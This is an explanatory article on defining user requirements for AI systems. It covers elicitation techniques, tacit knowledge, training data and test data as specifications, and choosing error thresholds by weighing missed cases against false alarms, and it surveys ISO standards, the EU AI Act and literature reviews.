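# Defining user requirements for AI systems: why there is no standard method and how much depends on the developer's judgement

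## What user requirements are and how analysts find them

Requirements engineering is the part of software development that involves finding out what a system has to do for the people it serves, writing that down, checking it and keeping it up to date. Most of this work comes before the programming, but some continues afterwards. Every software project involves some of it, including those that build AI systems. Textbooks describe broadly the same stages, but they don't contain a procedure that would reliably lead a newcomer to the right requirements. It is an open question how far such a procedure could be written, and how much will always depend on the judgement of the person doing the work.

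Mistakes at this stage can be expensive, though how expensive is disputed. Burkin (2023), in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, cites an often repeated estimate that a fault costs about 100 times more to fix after delivery than during requirements and design, or about five times more in small, non-critical systems. He also cites a later analysis of 171 projects, which in most cases found no significant increase in the time needed for late fixes. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, expect the stage to matter more in future. They argue that as AI agents make code cheap, engineers' effort moves from writing correct code to expressing requirements and checking results against them.

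### Requirements, stakeholders and analysts

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, or how well, that someone can check once the system exists. For a program that asks eight colleagues when they are free and proposes a meeting time, one requirement might be "The scheduler shall never propose an hour at which a participant already has a meeting." The field uses the word more loosely. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025), the reference vocabulary for a professional certificate, gives it three senses: a need that somebody perceives, a capability or property that a system shall have, and a written representation of either. It defines a user requirement as a requirement that expresses a user's need. Most of the difficulty lies in turning a need, which may go unwritten for years, into a checkable statement.

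A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system, pays for it or feels its effects. The scheduler's stakeholders include the people who call meetings, the people who must attend them, the firm that buys the licence and the staff who run the servers. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide* (2024), a reference work on software engineering, also counts regulators and people who stand to lose if the project succeeds, in this case perhaps the assistant whose job was to arrange meetings. Analysts can rarely consult everyone, so they pick a sample. Burkin warns that the requirements may then reflect only the people who were loudest or easiest to reach.

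The analyst is whoever works out the requirements. Glinz notes that "requirements engineer" is usually a role and not a job title; in small teams the developers often write the requirements themselves, and elsewhere a product manager may do it. Elicitation is the part of the work that involves finding out what stakeholders need, through interviews, observation, workshops or prototypes. In *Requirements Elicitation*, a survey of the techniques, Zowghi and Coulin (2005) prefer that word to "collection" because some requirements only emerge, or are invented, during the process.

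A quality requirement, also known as a non-functional requirement, concerns how well a system works, such as its speed, accuracy or security. Stakeholders tend to express these in a single word, such as "fast", which nobody can test. Burkin offers a testable replacement: with up to 500 people using the system at once, 95% of searches return results within 1.5 seconds, measured at the server. According to the *SWEBOK Guide*, such figures are usually arbitrary and often reflect what the client feels justified in asking for at the price. The guide recommends that engineers instead consider how value to the customer changes with performance. This curve runs from a fail point, below which worse performance reduces the value no further, to a perfection point, beyond which the customer cannot use any improvement. The sensible target is the level of performance at which value exceeds cost by the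 most.

### The requirements cycle

Analysts elicit, analyse, specify, validate and revise requirements in a loop. For the scheduler, the analyst first learns how the office arranges meetings now, then asks the people involved what goes wrong and what they want.

Analysis means looking through stakeholders' answers for gaps, ambiguities and conflicts. The *SWEBOK Guide* describes a technique called the "5 whys", in which the analyst keeps asking why something is the requirement until the answer is that otherwise the problem remains unsolved. For example, someone may ask for a button that emails every participant because half of them have not replied, which matters because nobody can set the date. The office needs replies, and the button was one person's guess at how to get them. When two stakeholders want incompatible things, the guide advises engineers against settling the matter on their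 own.

Specification means writing down what the parties have agreed, and a good specification contains more than requirements. Burkin explains why with a standard example, the doors of a train. The system requirement is that the doors stay closed while the train is moving. Software cannot perceive a moving train; it reads a number from a speed sensor. The software requirement is therefore that the door signal shall be "closed" whenever the measured speed is not zero. That secures the system requirement only if the sensor reads non-zero exactly when the train moves, and if the door motors obey the signal. Those are assumptions. Burkin writes the relation as

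SofReq, Asm, Dom ⊨ SysReq

which means that the software requirements, the assumptions and the relevant facts about the world (the "domain") together guarantee the system requirement. If one of the assumptions is false, the software can meet every line of its specification while the doors open on a moving train.

Next, in validation, stakeholders confirm that the written requirements match what they need. Glinz distinguishes this from verification, which checks that the requirements are well written. A specification can be clear, consistent and testable and still describe the wrong system. Analysts then revise the requirements, because needs change during a project even if the document has been frozen, and each change sends the analyst back to an earlier activity. In principle this cycle ends when the requirements are good enough, but Zowghi and Coulin observe that elicitation often ends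 when time or money runs out.

### Techniques for finding requirements

Zowghi and Coulin report that there are hundreds of elicitation techniques and approaches. Six common ones appear below, with strengths and weaknesses drawn mainly from their survey and from Burkin.

| Technique | What the analyst does | What it brings out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open interview | Holds a conversation without a fixed list of questions | Problems the analyst did not know to ask about | Whole topics, if the talk never reaches them |
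| Structured interview | Asks questions chosen in advance | Specific facts, thoroughly | New ideas, and anything the question-writer did not foresee |
| Workshop | Leads several stakeholders through the problem together | Conflicts between groups, and decisions that settle them | The views of people who will not contradict a dominant colleague or a boss |
| Observation | Watches people do their actual work | Habits that nobody thinks to mention | Some normal behaviour, because people act differently under observation; it is also slow and costly |
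| Scenario | Walks through a concrete story of use, step by step | The order of events, and what should happen when a step fails | Exceptions that nobody adds to the story |
| Prototype | Lets people try a sketch or partial version | Reactions to something they could not have described | Alternatives, once users grow attached to what they have seen |

Analysts also use introspection, which means imagining what they would want in the user's place without consulting any stakeholder. Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, called it undoubtedly the most common source of information at the time, and often a misleading one. They describe interface designers who watched tapes of novices learning a new program and were shocked at what looked like incompetence. When a word processor centres a headline too far to the right, a designer expects the user to work out why,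 but users tend to decide that computers are sometimes irritating and carry on. Zowghi and Coulin accept introspection as a starting point but think it is really effective only when the analyst has expert knowledge of the users' work.

In practice, analysts elicit requirements mostly by talking to people. In *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, 20 of 24 practitioners had used group sessions, mainly meetings and workshops. *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018), which draws on surveys from several countries, found that practitioners also use observation and scenarios, but less often. Analysts who rely on conversation can miss things they need to know, because some of them do not come up.

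### Tacit knowledge, or why asking is not enough

Tacit knowledge is what people know or care about but do not say unless something brings it out. Goguen and Linde give the example of tying shoelaces. When researchers have asked people how they do it, even those who tie theirs every morning explain it very badly, because nobody learns to tie a bow from a description. People's accounts of how they weave a basket or write a program also match only loosely what an observer sees them do, which social scientists call the say-do problem. Goguen and Linde conclude, "Don't ask people to describe activities that they do not normally describe", and anyone who does ask should not believe the answers.

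They go on to claim that no form of interview, questionnaire or group session can elicit tacit knowledge, but Breaux and Singhal call interviews the predominant technique for surfacing it. Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish two kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is merely unsaid. The office manager doesn't mention that the director's diary overrides everyone else's because it seems obvious, but a good question will bring it out. People can't access the second kind, such as how to tie shoelaces, by reflecting on it, so the analyst has to watch them. Eliciting even the first kind depends on the interviewer noticing that something is missing. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) reviews the ways interviewers fail at this, including letting a contradictory answer pass and never raising an alternative.

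Another obstacle is that two people can talk at length without sharing the same categories. Goguen and Linde reproduce a survey interview in which the interviewer asks whether the respondent thinks of himself or herself as a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. The respondent answers "As a person" and then, after more prompting, as a Christian. The form has no box for that, so the reply probably ends up under "other". In another of their cases, nobody noticed the mismatch until too late. Some workers wanted a place where they could look at documents together, and they were consulted on and approved a design that added a protruding section to a long table. Validation on paper consists only of such consultation and approval. Once the section was in place, its angle made joint viewing harder than before.

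Analysts use prototypes largely to catch such errors while they are still easy to fix. The more closely a prototype resembles the finished system, the more it can reveal. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) points out that realistic interactive prototypes simulate real use, so they can help settle quality requirements as well as functions.

### Three things "standard" can mean

People who ask whether there is a standard approach to defining user requirements may mean a standard process, technique or result. In a standard process, everyone follows the same steps. With a standard technique, everyone carries out a given step in the same way, for instance by asking the same interview questions in the same order. With a standard result, the requirements are the same whoever does the work.

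There is more or less a standard process for defining requirements, and an international standard for it, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. Burkin sees the same underlying activities in projects that produce hundreds of pages of specification and in teams that keep only a running list of tasks and some tests. But Zowghi and Coulin conclude that published models of elicitation mostly amount to a "generic roadmap", because the tasks and their order depend on the project.

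Techniques vary much more. Zowghi and Coulin write that elicitation is still "more of an art than a science". Drawing on work by Hickey and Davis, they list four reasons why an analyst picks a technique: it is the only one the analyst knows, it is the analyst's favourite, the project's methodology prescribes it, or the analyst feels intuitively that it will work. Only the third gives a rule that someone else could apply. Results also depend on who uses the technique. The usefulness of interviews in particular, they say, can vary significantly with the interviewer's skill.

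A standard result is the most demanding of the three, because analysts who follow the same steps can easily reach different results. Suppose two analysts take on the meeting scheduler for the same office. Both interview the office manager, analyse what they hear, write a specification and bring it back for approval. The manager tells each of them that people reply when the office asks for their free hours. The first analyst records an assumption, "participants reply within three days", and specifies a system that waits. The second asks what happened with the last few meetings, learns that two people never replied, and adds a requirement that the scheduler shall send reminders. Burkin uses the same contrast to show how an assumption decides what a system has to include. The analysts also interpret the word "participate" differently. The first takes it to mean attending from beginning to end,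 while the second counts people who join remotely for ten minutes, so her scheduler has to record who attends which part.

Both specifications are clear and testable, and the manager, who sees only one at a time, finds nothing wrong with either. The analysts followed the same steps and, on paper, used the same technique. The specifications differ because of one follow-up question and one reading of a word, neither of which the cycle prescribed.

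### Values, experience and expertise

Such disagreements become harder to settle when they concern values. A value is something that a person or group considers important or good, such as privacy or fairness. A values-specific requirement is meant to protect or promote a stated value. For example, to protect privacy, the scheduler shall show colleagues only whether an hour is free, not the title of the appointment.

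The values people state may not be the ones they act on. Goguen and Linde describe two consultants at a large American university whose schemes to help students kept running into difficulty. The consultants came to believe that the administration's real concern was looking after the faculty, and that it could not say so because this contradicted the official mission statement. It is hard to tell from the anecdote whether they were right, but an analyst working from the mission statement would never have considered the possibility. In a study of their own, Goguen and Linde pieced together an organisation's value system from the judgements in its members' jokes and stories.

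Much depends on the analyst's expertise, meaning measurably better performance, which years of experience do not guarantee. Zowghi and Coulin describe a large gap between novice and expert analysts, but they also report that the field has no agreed metrics for how well elicitation has gone. Without such metrics, it is unclear how anyone would identify the experts except by seniority. Experimenters can get round this by setting a test problem whose relevant facts and requirements they already know. They then measure an analyst's elicitation effectiveness as the share of these that the analyst finds.

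## Why an AI system is hard to specify in advance

The central requirement for the meeting scheduler was that it never propose an hour when a participant already has a meeting. A programmer can turn that sentence into code, and a tester who finds a single double booking has found a bug. Suppose the office also wants software that transcribes its meetings. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) uses transcription as an example of a function that is hard to specify. "Return the text spoken within the audio file" describes the task, but a developer can't work out from it how to do the task, and a tester can't work out how many wrong words are too many.

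Researchers give three main reasons, some stronger than others, why an AI system is hard to specify in advance: developers train it on data instead of writing rules, nobody can state the correct output for every input, and the output may differ from one run to the next.

### Training data as part of the specification

In conventional development, people agree on rules and programmers write them down. A program that computes tax deductions follows the tax code, and anyone can compare the two. This work is deductive because it applies general rules to particular cases. In machine learning, which is inductive, developers collect examples, such as recordings paired with correct transcripts, and a training algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit them. Whatever rule the model follows is contained in numerical parameters that nobody wrote. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*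 (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019), a small study based on interviews with four data scientists, describes this change as one "from coding to training". *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024), a literature review, reports that the change makes behaviour hard to anticipate and that specification is among the most prevalent challenges.

If the examples determine what the system does, choosing them is part of specifying it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some developers trained models to detect the disease in chest scans but used children's scans for comparison. The models learned to tell adults from children, which nobody had asked for and no written requirement would have revealed. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) argues more generally that assumptions about where a system will operate often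 stay implicit in the choice of dataset, and that specifying training data is still an open problem.

Kästner compares machine learning to requirements engineering. An analyst generalises from interviews to a specification, much as a training algorithm generalises from data to a model. Training on unrepresentative data is like consulting only the most vocal stakeholders. The comparison fails at validation, because stakeholders can read a specification and object to it, but they can rarely tell from a model's parameters whether it fits their problem.

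One response is to specify the data first. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, proposed treating test data as the requirements specification and training data as the design specification. Developers usually split one dataset into training and test data, so the two resemble each other, but nobody has established that either resembles the conditions in which the system will work. Kuwajima and colleagues proposed that the parties agree on those conditions at the start. In their example, a detector for self-driving cars has to tell pedestrians from vehicles. The test images are 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. The detector must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each by night.

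Those are proper requirements, since anyone can check them once the detector exists. But they cover only the conditions that somebody thought of. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a catalogue of hazards for computer vision that already had 1,469 entries, and these can combine in far more ways. Conditions on the road also change after the test data are complete. The 90% and 80% figures depend on someone's judgement too. Kuwajima and colleagues explain them, sensibly, by saying that pedestrians get priority because many are about on fine days.

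Many teams now write instructions, called a prompt, for a large language model that another company trained, instead of training their own. Developers again write their part of the specification in words, but the model's training fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models fill these gaps. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked the outputs against all of them.

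In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. It did much better on formatting requirements (70.7%) than on requirements that apply only under some condition (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. When the provider updated the model, large drops in accuracy were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the prompts grew longer.

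These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models in the experiment inferred more of the unstated requirements, so current ones would probably do better. But a model can only infer what people usually want. Breaux and Singhal point out that needs stakeholders never say or write down are unlikely to appear in training data. If one office lets the director's diary override everyone else's, somebody still has to find that out and state it, even with a better model.

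### When nobody can state the correct output

Kästner gives the example of an ordinary function that takes a date and returns the next day's date. Rules determine the correct answer for every input, and nobody would accept a program that got only 99% of dates right. For a model that looks for cancer in a scan, there are no such rules to check against. People use machine learning largely because they don't know the rules or can't write them down.

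Daniel Berry, a requirements researcher at the University of Waterloo, recalls in his slides *RE for AI* (2021) that he asked AI developers how to write a specification that would settle whether an AI does its task correctly. They shrugged. When he asked how they knew a finished system was correct, they listed performance measures at length. He then asked which values of those measures would show that it was correct, and they shrugged again.

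His own answer, which he works out in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, is to use people doing the same task as the yardstick. Two of the measures he uses are standard:

- Recall is the share of the correct answers that the system finds.
- Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct.

Suppose a system must pick out images that contain a stop sign. Human experts label a set of images, and each expert's recall and precision are measured against the agreed labels. Berry calls the averages humanly achievable recall and precision, and suggests that a system for a life-critical task should at least match them. His specification consists of the measures, their acceptable values, the facts about the system's use that justify those values and, for a learned system, the training data.

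The facts about use matter because the same figures can be acceptable in one place and dangerous in another. Berry imagines a system that searches 1,000 images, 200 of which show stop signs. It returns 400 images, and 190 of them show a stop sign. Recall is 190/200, or 95%, and precision is 190/400, or 47.5%. This is useful for assembling training images. Someone has to throw out the 210 wrong ones, but checking 400 images is much quicker than searching 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody would have time to check the same system's results. The car would keep braking for signs that aren't there, and the drivers behind might run into it.

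Berry also connects this with the kind of formula that Burkin applied to train doors, which holds only if its assumptions about the world are true. With conventional software, developers can use logic alone to determine whether the code meets its specification, and they need evidence only for the link to the world. In a learned system, the specification includes data about the world, so it needs evidence too. One of the formula's assumptions must be that the data are representative.

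Berry doesn't think any of this yields a yes-or-no test. He writes that whether the imitation is good enough "will be a matter of judgment". For example, a team must decide what to do if one measure just misses its target and all the others beat theirs, and how quick checking must be before people will put up with it. Berry compares such a specification with a request for a "friendly user interface".

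Human performance gives developers a target, but it works best where people already do the task well. Berry mentions his son's start-up, which is building AI for medical decisions that people find difficult because there are too many data to take in. Matching human performance may be a modest goal there. Berry also accepts what people do as correct "while trying to avoid bias", but recognising that experts are biased requires some standard other than what the experts do. Someone must also decide whose performance to match, since a hospital's best radiologist and its average one would set different targets.

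Open-ended tasks may have no agreed answers to compare a system's output with. For example, many different summaries of an email discussion can be good. Kästner suggests having people judge each summary against criteria such as whether it is helpful, covers the main points and is reasonably short. Those criteria are requirements, and an analyst has to find them the same way as any other requirements.

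Stakeholders who can't give the right answer for any single case can often still say how two answers should relate. In one of Kästner's examples, a model that sets credit limits should never offer the richer customer less if two customers differ only in income. In another, a cancer model should give the same result when someone crops the image slightly. An analyst could elicit rules like these in an ordinary interview. In practice, however, teams seldom reject a model for breaking such a rule once. They measure how often it breaks the rule and then have to decide what rate is acceptable.

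### Thresholds and the price of a mistake

Teams have to judge an AI system against a threshold, rather than with a test it simply passes or fails, because a model that reads scans, for example, is right about some patients and wrong about others, and they have no specification that rules out the errors. Another argument attributes the need for a threshold to varying output, but Kästner rejects its premise that an AI system may answer differently each time. Most machine-learned models are deterministic in use, so a model that misses a tumour on a scan will miss it again on the same scan.

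An invented example shows how much depends on the threshold, even when nothing else varies. A hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate. A model gives each patient a risk score, and nurses get an alarm when the score passes the threshold. Setting A uses a low threshold and setting B a high one. The last column shows what happens if the hospital switches the alarms off.

| | Setting A | Setting B | No alarms |
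|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients caught | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| False alarms | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Recall | 90/100 = 90% | 60/100 = 60% | 0% |
| Precision | 90/990 = 9.1% | 60/160 = 37.5% | none to measure |
| Accuracy | 9,090/10,000 = 90.9% | 9,860/10,000 = 98.6% | 9,900/10,000 = 99.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, and it is highest when the system does nothing. In a similar example from Kästner on cancer screening, one patient in 2,000 has the disease, so always answering "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time. A has higher recall and B has higher precision, so the measures can't determine which to choose.

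To choose, the hospital has to compare the two kinds of mistake. Let *m* be the harm of missing a patient whom the staff could have caught, and *f* the harm of one false alarm. The total harm is 10*m* + 900*f* under A and 40*m* + 100*f* under B. A is better when

30*m* > 800*f*, or *m* > 26.7*f*.

Setting A is better only if one missed patient is worse than about 27 false alarms. The patient records show who deteriorated, but an algorithm cannot work out this ratio from them, so someone has to elicit it or assume it. A developer who picks the setting with the higher accuracy has assumed, perhaps without realising it, that a missed patient is no worse than a false alarm.

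Medical statisticians know this problem well. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, call it a myth that a statistician can calculate the best threshold directly from the data. They discuss a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. By their estimates, 95% of patients die or suffer severe harm if doctors miss the cancer, against 15% if doctors find it, while 5% suffer serious complications from an unnecessary operation. Finding a cancer is then worth 95 − 15 = 80, or 16 times the harm of a needless operation, and the threshold for surgery should be

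5 / (5 + 80) ≈ 6%.

In the same data, a threshold of 31% gives the fewest total errors. At 6%, the model finds 98% of the cancers and correctly clears 61% of the patients who don't have cancer. At 31%, it clears 85% of those patients but finds only 88% of the cancers, so it misses one more cancer patient in every ten.

Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people for the largest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true case. They add that a risk-averse person might want a threshold as low as 1%, which means tolerating 99 needless operations for each cancer found. The invented hospital deals with a different illness, but if it used these ratios, it would choose setting B at 16 and setting A at 99. The answer also depends on whom the analyst asks, because physicians' judgements tend to differ from patients'. Wynants and colleagues think the patients' views ultimately matter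 more. Local conditions matter too, since a false positive does more damage where waiting lists are long and it delays someone who needs treatment.

Even a carefully elicited ratio may be too simple, because the calculation treats the 900th false alarm as no worse than the first. Berry notes that many false alarms can discourage the people who have to check them. If nurses begin to ignore the alarms, setting A will catch fewer than 90 patients. The hospital would learn more about this from a trial on one ward than from asking the nurses to predict their own behaviour.

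Many systems that use language models produce different output from run to run, so someone must also choose how to measure success over repeated attempts. Breaux and Singhal describe a popular measure for AI agents, pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds in half of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The first figure matters to a programmer who asks for five drafts and keeps the best, and the second to an office that lets the agent send five letters without checking them. Agents also choose their own steps, and Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, argue from interviews with practitioners that nobody can fully anticipate an agent's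 behaviour at design time.

### Is any of this new?

Arguably, this difficulty is not unique to AI, since conventional software also had vague and changing requirements. Breaux and Singhal recall that the engineer Winston Royce complained in 1970 that people analysed requirements but did not experience them until testing began, and only then discovered the gaps. Kästner observes that comprehensive formal specifications are rare, and that engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable components. Software testers call the difficulty of knowing what a program should output the oracle problem. In the lecture slides *Model Quality*, Kästner quotes the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, who noted in 1982 that people write some programs precisely because they don't know the answer.

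Although Berry emphasises judgement, his position is close to this view. After listing what a specification for an AI must contain, he concludes that analysts can elicit it with existing methods, and that the work is "not very different" from requirements engineering for any complex system that interacts with the world. For example, an analyst can ask in an ordinary interview how many false alarms ward staff would accept. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues, however, say it is unclear whether existing methods are sufficient.

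The objection refutes most of the argument that AI systems are hard to specify because their output varies. Burkin's testable version of "fast" has nothing to do with AI, yet it also sets a threshold on something that varies. Existing ways of writing such requirements should work for AI systems too, although agents will need more of them.

This objection is weaker against the argument that nobody can state the correct output. That problem is old, but it used to be confined mostly to quality requirements and unusual programs. When a conventional program gave a wrong answer, developers called it a bug even if they never fixed it, so they didn't have to agree in advance on an acceptable error rate. With a learned system they do, and the rate applies to the system's main function. Trade-offs like the one between missed patients and false alarms therefore become a routine part of the work.

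The argument about training data is the strongest. A careful reader of the train-door specification could notice that it takes the speed sensor for granted, but nobody could tell from the words "detect Covid-19 in chest scans" that the comparison patients were children. An analyst would have to ask where the data came from and whom they leave out, and the older techniques have no step that prompts this question. Vogelsang and Borg add that analysts need to understand performance measures before they can state good requirements for a learned system. An analyst who doesn't know what recall and precision are, for example, is unlikely to ask a nurse about the 27 false alarms.

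## What standards, laws and published methods prescribe

If the older techniques have no step that prompts an analyst to ask where the training data came from, a standard could add one. International standards exist for requirements engineering and for the life cycle and quality of AI systems. The European Union has turned some of the same concerns into legal duties, and researchers have published dozens of methods. Whether these documents disprove the claim that there is no standard method depends on whether they standardise the process, the technique or the result.

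### International standards

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 is the general standard for requirements engineering. Researchers still cite the 2018 edition, for example in *Systematic Mapping Protocol. Generative AI-Augmented Requirements Engineering* (2026). The standard divides the work into analysing the business problem, defining what stakeholders need and defining what the system must do. It lists the properties of a well-written requirement, such as being unambiguous, feasible and verifiable, and outlines the documents a project should produce. It gives interviews, workshops and observation as examples of elicitation techniques, but the analyst chooses which to use.

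The standard therefore prescribes the process and the form of the resulting specification, but not its content. The two conflicting specifications for the meeting scheduler could both meet all its criteria. An auditor could spot a vague sentence or a missing heading, but not a wrong assumption about the office.

ISO/IEC 5338, published in 2023, covers the life cycle of AI systems. It adapts existing standards for systems and software and adds processes for acquiring knowledge, preparing data and continuously checking that a released system still works. This fills part of the gap, because a team that followed it would have had a stage at which to ask whose chest scans were in the Covid-19 data, but someone would still have had to spot the problem.

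ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, is a quality model, meaning an organised list of the qualities a system can have. It belongs to the ISO/IEC 25000 series on software quality. *What's up with Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, a 2021 research review by Ahmad, Bano and colleagues, cites Kuwajima's view that most software standards, including that series, did not apply to machine learning and did not support ethical requirements. ISO/IEC 25059 adds qualities such as robustness, transparency and the user's ability to control the system, along with the reduction of societal and ethical risks. The hospital could use it as a checklist, for example as a reminder to specify how often its alarm must be right, but it contains no target figures and no way to weigh a missed patient against a false alarm. A separate standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, covers ethical values in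 more detail.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on the developers of high-risk AI systems. These systems include software for recruitment and credit scoring, and many AI components of medical devices. The hospital's alarm would probably count as high-risk. Five of the duties relate most closely to requirements, and the wording of each leaves a decision to the developer.

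| Duty | Words in the Act | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" | How much risk is acceptable, and whose judgement counts |
| Data | Datasets must be "sufficiently representative" | Which groups and conditions the data have to cover |
| Transparency | Systems must be "sufficiently transparent" | What the people using the system need to understand |
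| Human oversight | Measures must be "commensurate with the risks" | Who can override the system, and when |
| Accuracy | Systems need "an appropriate level of accuracy" | Which measure to use and what value to require |

The Act does make these decisions harder to avoid. Developers have to test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the hospital's supplier could not test the alarm first and then declare whatever recall it achieved good enough. The Act contains much less about technique than about process, and none of the five duties requires a developer to consult nurses or patients or prescribes how to interview them.

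In a few places the Act does set the requirement itself. When a system uses biometric data to identify people at a distance, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions, but two analysts working on the same system should both arrive at it. Lawmakers could write this rule because they had settled the underlying question of values themselves for one narrow use. They could hardly do the same for accuracy, since no single recall figure would suit recruiters, banks and hospitals.

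European standards are supposed to supply more detail. A developer who follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the kind of system, partly because the standards were not ready. A harmonised standard could specify how to document a threshold and test against it. But choosing the number for a standard that covers many industries will be difficult for the same reason as in the Act.

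### What the literature reviews found

Researchers can be more specific than lawmakers, and several reviews have collected their proposals. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) added another year of studies to a 2021 review by the same team. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues searched more widely. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning-Based AI Systems* (Martins, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the existing reviews, and *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered agents built on large language models. All of these researchers searched databases by keyword, discarded papers that didn't fit, and followed references and citations to find more.

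| Review | Period covered | Records found | Works kept | Evidence in those works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues, first review | To August 2020 | 2,048 | 27 studies | 18 empirical, 9 ideas only |
| Ahmad and colleagues, second review | To mid-2021 | 2,787 | 43 studies | 30 empirical, 13 without evaluation |
| Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues | To July 2023 | 1,790 | 126 studies | 74 propose a solution; 43 case studies |
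| Martins and colleagues | To late 2023 | 193 | 9 reviews | Secondary sources only |
| Ge and colleagues | 2022 to 2026 | 5,354 screened | 355 papers, 26 of them on requirements | 20 of 26 requirements contributions directly evaluated |

Many papers were discarded partly because researchers prefer to study using AI to do requirements work. Of the first ten results that Ahmad and colleagues looked at from one database, eight were about this and only two were about requirements for AI.

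Some of the studies that the table counts as empirical had little to do with finding out what users need. Of the 30 in Ahmad's second review, 14 are case studies, 8 are experiments, and the rest are surveys or interviews. Some of the case studies took place in organisations, such as a freight company and a health-care start-up. Others needed no client, including one that used images of digits and another that used five recorded image streams from a robotics competition. The experiments were even less concerned with users' needs. In one, researchers added noise to road images to see whether a vision system still worked, and in another they measured the force needed to insert a surgical needle. Such results can help engineers to specify a system once somebody has decided what it is for. But going by the review's summaries, none of the eight experiments compared two ways of finding out what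 people need.

The closest figure to a count of methods tested in industry comes from Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues. Of the 74 studies that propose a solution, 22 (30%) also contain evaluation research, which means applying a technique in practice or investigating how people use one. This probably overstates industrial testing, because observing current practice can also count as evaluation research. Twenty of the 74 contain validation research, which is work on a solution that nobody has yet put into practice. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues conclude that most proposals need more validation in industry. Their categories also depend on judgement, and in a check on five papers the researchers agreed on 17 of 20 classifications.

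In the same review, 40 of the 126 studies used an established practice for elicitation, most often interviews (16 studies). Only three used an established practice for specification, while 30 proposed a new one. This difference would be expected if AI makes requirements harder to write down than to ask about. The review's table of new practices has 109 entries, some of them repeats. With so many alternatives, probably none has become the standard technique.

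#### The gaps that recur

Data requirements come up in nearly every review. Researchers agree that someone must specify what the training data should contain, but the methods for doing so are new. Ahmad and colleagues found that all the empirical work on data requirements in their sample dated from 2019 or later. Quality requirements such as fairness and explainability can also conflict, and five studies in the sample examined how to calculate the trade-offs, for example whether to give up some accuracy for fairness. None of the studies of ethics and trustworthy AI were empirical, although analysts might most want tested guidance in those areas.

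A third gap concerns users. For their first review, Ahmad and colleagues compared the research with Google's guidebook for designers of AI products, which tells designers to start with users' needs and consider whether AI is a good way to meet them. They found that researchers had concentrated on data and explanations and had done little on identifying users' needs. They also found no clear research from a requirements perspective on user control, feedback or the handling of errors. They later proposed their own human-centred framework. Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues, who reviewed more than four times as many studies, still list the distance between machine-learning engineers and end users among the most common challenges.

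In their review of reviews, Martins and colleagues conclude that traditional practices are unsuitable for AI systems, but elsewhere in the paper they write that the suitability of existing techniques "remains unclear". The second statement fits their evidence better, because a lack of tests can't show that a technique fails. They also report one review in which the improvised practices of start-ups seemed to improve performance and satisfaction, while others doubted that improvised methods were good enough.

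The nine reviews that Martins and colleagues examined are not fully independent. Two are by Ahmad, and the second includes the studies from the first. Martins and colleagues counted both, despite their rule for excluding preliminary versions. The reviews may therefore agree about data, explainability and communication partly because they cover the same papers. Martins and colleagues include studies in real projects and a requirements process designed for machine learning in their research agenda.

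#### Reviews from 2026

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls requirements engineering the least studied phase of development. It also describes requirements engineering proposals for machine learning as weakly evaluated, though it relies on a 2021 mapping study for this point. It reports that teams working with language models increasingly encode requirements as reference datasets, scoring rules and thresholds, which they run against the system throughout its life. This resembles Kuwajima's earlier proposal to treat test data as the specification. It makes checking more uniform, but someone still has to decide what goes into the dataset and how to score it.

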